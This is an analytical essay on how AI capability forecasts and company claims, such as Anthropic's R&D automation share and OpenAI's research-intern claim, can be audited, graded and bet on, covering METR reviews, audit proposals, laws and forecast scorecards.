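An outsider would need to know how the index weights different tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person two hours, while the other 74 would take ten hours each. Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 52 of the 792 hours, or about 7%. The outsider would also need to know which work the records miss. A decision made in conversation leaves less of a written record than a task given to an agent, so an index based on such records could overstate AI's share.

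Next, people would have to rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings. Suppose this showed that the model recognises 90% of the AL4 work but also gives AL4 to 10% of everything else. If π is the true share of AL4 work, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26,

so π is 20%, not 26%.

The February figure is some reassurance. If the same model had rated February's records with the same instructions, an error rate of 10% would have produced a share of about 10% that month, rather than under 1%. But the error rate could have risen since, because more AL3 work gives the model more chances to mistake it for AL4. The outsider would therefore need a sample from August, and evidence that the rating model and its instructions had stayed the same.

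### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defines a "research intern" as an AI system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

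Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. However, the reference to tasks of "a few days" had already appeared in Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not make up the whole definition afterwards. The definition lacks a success rate and a limit on how much help the system may get.

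Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. As eWeek points out, this shows how much work people hand to agents, but not how many researchers the agents could replace. Failed overnight runs also count towards the total.

Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half still needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are at most one working day long, so they are not direct evidence about tasks that take a few days.

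OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose the classifier reviewed 1,000 tasks and counted 400 successes, 200 failures and 400 uncertain cases. The reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%.

An outsider checking OpenAI's claim would need a random sample of the longer tasks, including the uncertain and abandoned ones, with a record of every intervention. The researchers who set the tasks could say whether they had used the results. The outsider would also need a success threshold that OpenAI had written down before September. Without one, an audit could establish how well the system works, but not whether OpenAI met its goal.

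OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Under this requirement, more companies would report their progress, but their claims would be no easier to check.

### The January 2026 proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

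A forecast about progress falls within this scope only if it affects one of those risks. For example, an auditor could examine a claim that a model cannot yet automate AI research, because a company might use that claim to justify weaker safeguards. A chief executive's prediction of AGI by 2027 would probably fall outside the scope.

The proposal would give auditors access to much of what a forecaster would want, such as training processes, the allocation of computing power, the internal workings of models and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could work at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

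Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice and is their recommended starting point for all frontier developers. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
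- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take even less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes a model. Each finding would therefore state the conditions under which it is valid and expire when they are no longer met. This approach would suit forecasts well, because the evidence behind them changes with every new model.

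To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring companies and auditors to disclose their financial links and use standard contract terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between audit work and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, could withdraw accreditation.

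The paper does not settle who should pay for audits. If the company being audited pays, the auditor has a reason to please it, so the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives. Some of its more than forty authors work for organisations that could gain from a market for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These authors know the practical problems well, but readers should allow for their interest in the outcome.

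### AVERI

Miles Brundage, the lead author, once led policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote these ideas. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a nonprofit think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI works on standards and incentives and does not perform audits itself, so it cannot verify Anthropic's 26% figure.

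AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted in order to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a Fortune article. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI accepts free use of frontier developers' models but not their money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It does accept money from the developers' employees. Brundage told The Decoder that these employees want more accountability and "know where the bodies are buried".

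AVERI cannot make a company accept an audit. Brundage hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits even if governments don't. Customers and insurers have good reason to ask whether a system is safe and works, but less reason to pay for a check on a forecast about 2030.

### How METR checked an Anthropic survey

METR already does something close to an audit of company claims. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. These employees were making a short-range capability forecast with inside knowledge, because the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest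 improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The table containing the question also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have influenced the answers.

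Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them, but following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Even if AI cannot do the whole job, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction of research, which could make progress much faster.

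METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The survey was done before the model's release in February, so its three-month window had closed, or nearly closed, when METR published the review on 8 May. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this later evidence.

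Anthropic agreed to correct its description of the survey. METR (2026) therefore published two versions of the review, one covering the original report and one accounting for the expected changes.

### METR's report on the pace of research

METR's next project at Anthropic went much further. From August to October 2026 it investigated how quickly the company's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its list of evidence, which includes scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents, about 15 staff interviews and forecasts of a future model's results. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

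Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

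Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 shortly before, with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed access to the private version to find this.

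Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share w of the development process by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, then

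overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/k).

With k at 12 and w at 55%, the overall speed-up is about 2.

Findings like METR's can also help grade earlier forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That now looks too low, although 1.3 is at the edge of what METR considers plausible and the two estimates may measure slightly different things.

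Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted so much evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the report's findings depended on it.

### What outsiders may publish

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Its agreements with them have also varied:

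| METR's work in 2026 | Private evidence | Developer's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report (May) | Survey questions and internal monitoring results | Could veto the review | No veto and no redactions |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Two versions of the model and its unedited reasoning | Had to approve the post | METR says its conclusions did not change |
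| Report on Anthropic's pace of research (November) | Training data, unreleased models' scores and interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Most of the best evidence removed |

Companies with a right of veto could bias the public record by suppressing unfavourable reviews. In the May case, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no vetoes. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also plans to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the assessments into a public report on the industry.

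The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. They publish selected results and are not required to publish everything they find. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation for its detailed 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer's models, because anyone can download them. Both bodies mainly test what finished models can do, which reveals little about how fast research is moving inside a company.

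Embedded evaluators could learn more. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important metrics, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. METR's November report came from a separate project that began earlier.

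If those metrics include the R&D Automation Index, embedded evaluators could check the 26% figure by rating a sample of the work themselves. Forecasters would benefit most if the evaluators published the same few figures on fixed dates, whether or not Anthropic liked the results.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban could cover a forecast about such a risk, but the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. Brundage discussed the weaknesses of both laws on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

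Two California bills deal more directly with audits. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 and give the public a way to report misconduct. Both could improve the supply of auditors, but neither is about forecasts. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, shortly before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

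The EU comes closest to covering forecasts. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, test them and appoint outside experts to help. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories that sort a risk into tiers must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include the assumptions behind it.

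Such an estimate is a capability forecast with a written method. The code does not require anyone to score it later. But developers send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the office could keep every dated version and compare the estimates with what happened. The only new evidence it would need from the companies is the tier each new model had reached.

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no legal force. It covers how the companies control their systems, so a company could honour it fully and still publish an unchecked forecast.

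### How to audit a capability forecast

Suppose a company publishes this forecast: "Claude will lead half of Anthropic's AI research and development by February 2027." The index behind the forecast rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An auditor would first trace both figures to the original records, have people rate a sample from each month, and confirm that the definition of "leads" had not changed.

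The auditor would then run the code from the raw data to the published graph, which is fairly routine work.

Testing the assumptions takes more judgement. A straight line through the two figures rises by about four points a month and reaches 50% around February 2027. An S-shaped curve, on which the log-odds rise steadily, gives a very different date:

- At 1%, the log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60.
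- At 26%, they are ln(0.26/0.74) = −1.05, a rise of 0.59 a month.
- At 50%, they are zero, which takes another 1.8 months, until October 2026.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Two figures are not enough to determine which curve is right. An auditor could ask for the monthly figures in between and, by November 2026, could also ask whether the share had passed 50% in October.

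Those requests are part of a wider search for undisclosed results. A company that calculated its index in five ways could publish only the version that rose fastest, so the auditor would ask for all five. The auditor would also look for unreleased models and failed experiments that suggest slower progress, and for earlier forecasts the company had dropped.

Internal forecasts would be especially useful, because a company probably knows better than anyone what its next model will do. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts of a future model's results. A company could publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast before it finished training the model, and let an auditor confirm that the text behind the hash was complete and clear. Once the model was public, anyone could score the forecast. After a few years, the scores would show whether the company predicts its own progress well, without revealing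 its plans in advance.

Finally, the auditor would list who gains if people believe the forecast. When METR's report came out, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. The auditor would have to disclose its own interests too, including shares, free computing power and recent jobs at AI companies.

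The auditor would give several opinions instead of one. It might be highly confident that the 26% was correct and the calculation sound, less confident that the trend would last until February, and unwilling to say whether the forecast would come true. Accountants separate their conclusions in much the same way under ISAE 3400. The opinions would also need an expiry condition. For example, they could lapse if the index for any later month fell outside the range the forecasting model had predicted.

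### Cost, secrecy and capture

Audits take scarce experts away from other work. AVERI's budget of $13 million for 14 people over two years is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, four auditors working for 11 weeks, the length of METR's investigation at Anthropic, would cost about $390,000. A small research group could not afford this for every forecast, but a large AI company easily could. OpenAI reports that its top tenth of agent users each consume more than $7,000 of computing a day at list prices, so 11 working weeks of computing for one of these users costs about as much as the audit.

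Auditors could give smaller forecasters a simpler check of data and code, and funders could pay for full audits of the few forecasts that influence policy most. Finding time for audits may be harder than finding money, since METR took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, to review one section of a risk report.

Companies also have a reasonable case for secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". In his full statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he adds that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis.

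The road-map argument is stronger for training methods than for results, because a company can reveal that its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before without explaining how. A second auditor could independently examine the redacted evidence and announce only whether it agreed with the first. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a subpoena to get it. People outside the company could then judge the evidence without it being published, though documents are more likely to leak when many people have seen them.

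Auditor capture is harder to prevent. An auditor may go easy on a company that pays its fees, provides its computing or might hire its staff. METR takes no fees, but Anthropic could decline to invite it back. So far METR has not behaved like a captured auditor. In May it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic continued to work with it, and in November METR said that the August report had understated the acceleration. But one company's tolerance of criticism does not reliably prevent capture, particularly once that company has shareholders to answer to.

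Cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial links would help, but developers would still choose their own auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a public body could use to hire an auditor for each of them on a fixed term. A developer could then dispute a finding but could not replace the auditor who made it.

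## How forecast authors are held to their commitments

Few AI forecasts are audited, so readers mostly depend on forecasters' own promises, which may include grading old predictions, correcting errors, publishing updates or paying money if a prediction fails.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grade old predictions | Usually nobody, though a funder or a law could | Some credibility, if readers notice |
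| Correct errors | A journal's editor for a published paper, nobody for a blog post | Embarrassment, if a critic publicises the error |
| Publish updates | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| Pay if wrong | The other bettor, or whoever holds the money | The stake, or a reputation for not paying |

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was planned for the second quarter but came out in August, partly because the group had been busy with other publications. Nobody could have made the group publish sooner, and it faced no penalty for the delay.

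Updates are still useful when they come, because readers can see whether a forecaster keeps moving in the same direction, which would suggest slow learning. Daniel Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025. Then in spring 2026 his median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, as *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) notes. (An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.)

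Corrections help most when they appear alongside the original claim. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which explains the dates in *AI 2027*, now includes a note that changes to the model lengthened one author's timelines, so anyone who follows an old link can see that the forecast has changed.

### AI 2027 grades its first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that numerical measures of AI progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

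The "pace of progress" multiplier compares how long something took with how long the scenario allowed for it:

pace = predicted time / actual time.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI took six months to reach that figure, in October, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or 33%, of the predicted pace. The authors calculated 44%, as one of them mentioned in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The choice of exact dates can easily explain the difference. Counting from the beginning of April to the end of June and the end of October gives 3/7, or 43%. Over such short periods, a few weeks can change the result by ten percentage points.

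OpenAI's revenue did better against the forecast than its valuation did. Revenue reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The authors averaged the revenue and valuation scores to get 80%, which implies a revenue score of about 116%.

The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software issues, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. If OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark is right, faulty tests may have made 85% unattainable.

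For METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which forecast is used. AI Futures Project reports that progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace of the wrongly plotted curve that the authors originally shared. The model run is a better test of the model, but the plotted curve better reflects what readers thought the forecast was.

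### Seventeen per cent of what?

The lowest known score was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies. Second Thoughts at first reported that uplift was 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that this was a misreading. After publishing *AI 2027*, they had reduced their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and this lowered the score.

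Suppose, for example, that the authors estimated uplift at 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted it would reach 1.5 by the end of the year. They later conclude that it was actually 1.05 in April and 1.25 in December. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 of the predicted 0.30 (17%) if measured from the original April estimate, or by 0.20 (67%) if measured from the corrected one.

A score of 17% in this example correctly shows that AI is well behind the scenario, but it is misleading about how fast uplift is growing. The authors could have reported the level and the growth separately. Lifland added some confusion by replying that progress was "17% slower than we predicted", which would mean a score of 83%. This looks like a slip, since Kokotajlo was explaining why the score was "only 17%". The blog's author corrected the post and regretted not contacting them before publishing.

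Nobody can observe uplift directly. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, while Anthropic's staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. An outside grader could therefore defend a score quite different from the one the authors gave.

### Two ways to average the same grades

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging within each category first and then across categories gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

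Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on pace. With equal weights, they make up 47% of the average. Suppose those seven had a mean score of exactly 100%. For the overall mean to be 75%, the other eight must average

(15 × 75% − 7 × 100%) / 8 = 53%.

If computing power instead counts as one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also average 53%, the overall result is 62%.

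AI Futures Project preferred categories because it did not want computing power to dominate the result. Most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason. The group also based its headline figure on the less favourable averages and reported the higher ones in the main text. But choosing the weights after seeing the scores can introduce bias, even if the authors are honest. They could have avoided this by publishing the categories and weights with the scenario.

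The choice makes a considerable difference to the dates. In *AI 2027*, the "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) happens over the course of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | How the authors got it | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest result by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
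| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

This method assumes that the pace in the first nine months will last. The authors did not expect it to, because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow. After allowing for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

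The qualitative grades involved more judgement. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors admitted that the real lead was probably two months or less. They also marked as correct a description of how developers train language models, but called it "an easy one" because it was already true when they published. A reader noticed that they had not graded the scenario's suggestion that companies would keep their best models to themselves for months. In the comments on AI Futures Project's blog, one of the authors agreed that the real gap between internal and released models was small and apologised for forgetting to grade the suggestion.

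### The August revision

By August 2026, the authors thought AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The new range is not directly comparable with the 65% from February, because AI Futures Project had changed the list of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench, and this would tend to raise the average. It also removed the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, and this would tend to lower the average. It now scored uplift from public models and from companies' internal models separately. It left out a prediction about the computing power of China's largest AI company for lack of data.

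Some of the increase was real. Lifland had said in the spring that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before, and that valuations had caught up with the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. A reader who trusted only official valuations disagreed, because OpenAI's was $852 billion. Lifland had relied on private trading in the companies' shares. The authors would have to grade the original list again to find out how much of the revision came from faster progress.

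They said their biggest error was their forecast of public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They wondered whether another measure would have been better, but still counted the forecast as a miss. They also called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because it had imagined China merging its AI projects and making computing power an overriding priority, and neither had happened.

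The August update also changed what the authors' forecasts mean. The dates now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The authors admitted they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none.

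Assuming no slowdown makes the forecasts clearer but harder to grade. If the automated coder arrives a year later than forecast and a government has imposed a three-month pause, someone has to decide whether the pause excuses the whole delay, three months of it or none. Forecasters could settle this in advance by listing which events would count as a slowdown and how much extra time each would allow.

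Time horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 will also be hard to grade. The original model's central path to a 2027 takeoff has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then, while a path at the same speed in the group's newer model has a horizon of about a working year (2,000 hours). The two figures are four doublings apart, and a reader asked which one was the prediction. METR's figure in May was just over three hours, so reaching even 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings in under eight months.

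### A hit rate without odds

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions for much longer. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). It never edits the original wording and gives a reason for every grade.

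State of AI Report gives its forecast accuracy as 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials. It would be 67% if every partial counted as a hit. The treatment of partials was especially important for the predictions made in 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. One of the five partials was about opposition to data centres in the United States. This opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report scored the prediction as a partial because it had also said the opposition would affect the 2026 election results.

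A hit rate of 48% could come from a very good forecaster or a very bad one, depending on how likely the events were. Suppose a well-informed outsider had given every prediction the same probability in advance, and the events were independent:

- At 30%, the outsider would expect about 21 hits. Getting 33 would be more than three standard deviations better, which would suggest real skill.
- At 50%, the outsider would expect 34 or 35, so 33 would be ordinary.
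- At 70%, the outsider would expect 48, and 33 would be terrible.

The authors say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that someone could get a high score by always predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They are right, but they gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how unlikely the events were. Readers also cannot check the authors' calibration, because the record does not show which predictions they thought almost certain and which they thought unlikely to come true.

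The results by topic have the same weakness. With half credit, the authors scored 75% on industry and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, in an analysis of the predictions from 2018 to 2024. They conclude that they are better at predicting what technology companies will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. But they made only four predictions about investment and four about geopolitics, and the industry predictions may simply have been easier. (The topics in the table add up to 57 predictions, although 59 had been graded by then.)

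The *State of AI Report* is stricter than *AI 2027* about late events. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this as a miss, although it says spending later passed that threshold. Under the AI Futures Project's method, the same prediction would get credit for being partly on pace. The strict rule is more useful to policymakers who need to know what will happen next year, while researchers adjusting a long-range scenario can learn more from the pace.

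The State of AI Report's website lets readers vote on its nine open predictions. If readers gave probabilities instead and the vote closed before any outcomes were known, the average of those probabilities could serve as a baseline. The authors would need to publish their own probabilities too.

A forecaster can also let someone else judge whether the predictions came true. The blogger who writes Planned Obsolescence entered her predictions for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, and the organisers resolved the questions. She then wrote up her errors. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

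### Outside graders and the same essay

Outside graders can reach opposite conclusions about a forecast even though their reputations don't depend on it. Several have graded *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its best-known predictions include AGI by 2027 and enormous spending on computing power.

The clearest miss in *How did Leo do?* (March 2026) is Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. A commenter objected that the gap was less than a factor of two with three months still to go, and the paper's author softened the wording.

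The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks 56 predictions by three forecasters, instead marks the revenue prediction as confirmed. It adds up the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which exceeds $270 billion a year, while acknowledging that companies do not report AI revenue separately. Most of what these cloud businesses sell, such as data storage, would exist without the recent AI boom. Amazon's cloud business took in about $91 billion in 2023 and Google's about $33 billion, so by this measure the prediction had already come true when Aschenbrenner made it.

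The graders also disagree about China. One commenter on *How did Leo do?* saw no sign of the arms race Aschenbrenner had expected between China and the United States. Another replied that Chinese companies had become much more competitive, which partly supported Aschenbrenner, but saw little evidence of a national push to build ever larger models. The author agreed that the evaluation had given China too little attention and added a section on it.

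Another commenter had built a live scorecard that listed three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as still open. The commenter had marked the prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best models. After reading the discussion, the commenter wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh, because Chinese developers may have caught up partly by training on the outputs of American models.

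These disputes are mostly about what the essay meant, not what happened. A scorecard should quote the original sentence beside its own version of the claim and check that the sentence is a prediction. One entry in the index is that no major AI company has committed a fixed share of its computing power or labour to safety research during a future period of rapid automation. The index marks this as still true, but the claim describes the present, so its accuracy is not evidence that anyone can forecast.

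### An independent tracker for AI 2027

The author of *AI 2027 Tracker*, who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's authors, found 53 predictions in *AI 2027*. AI agents collect evidence every week, and the author approves every change of status. After about a year, the results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
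| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author counts the 27 predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track as successes, a rate of 51%. Leaving out the "emerging" and untestable predictions raises the rate to 87% (27 of 31). The author has no category for failed predictions, so a scenario could miss every deadline without any prediction being marked wrong. The SWE-bench prediction, for example, missed its deadline, but the author describes it as running behind.

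The author considers the 51% broadly in line with the scenario team's 65%, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a speed relative to the predicted pace. If every development in the scenario progressed at exactly 65% of the predicted pace, all of them would be behind schedule.

The tracker's main conclusion is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own, about a year before a fictional AI does so in the scenario. This is a notable success for the forecast, though more for its direction than its timing. But finding security flaws is also a capability, so the result shows that some capabilities are ahead of schedule too. The author says most capability predictions are behind schedule, but the table labels only four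 predictions of any kind that way.

In February, the scenario's authors were unsure how well AI could hack without human help. The Mythos result came later, which explains part of the difference between the two evaluations.

### Public bets on AI

A bet gives at least one other person a reason to check the forecast, and the terms can reveal something about what each side believes. A person who risks $a to win $b expects to break even if their chance of winning is

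p = a / (a + b).

Several bets on AI have public terms:

| People | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | $10,000 each on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017 | Caplan paid $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030 | Open |
| Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor, 2022 | Whether an image generator could handle at least three of five difficult prompts by June 2025 | Alexander claimed victory in 2025 |
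| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16% | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Marcus pays $2,000 if AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage pays $20,000 | Open |

Brundage, who later founded AVERI, is risking $20,000 to win $2,000 for charity, so he should believe he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus only needs to believe his chance is above 9%. The odds show that Brundage was very confident, but not that Marcus thought AI would fail. Only a bet at even odds commits both sides equally to opposite views, though readers often assume that any bet does.

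Kapor and Kurzweil bet at even odds through Long Bets, a registry that the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002. Long Bets publishes the terms and each side's arguments, and requires bets to last at least two years. Both sides pay at the start so that the loser can't refuse to pay later, and the money eventually goes to the winner's chosen charity. But because each man gave up his $10,000 before anyone knew the outcome, the loser of the bet loses only the choice of charity and some reputation.

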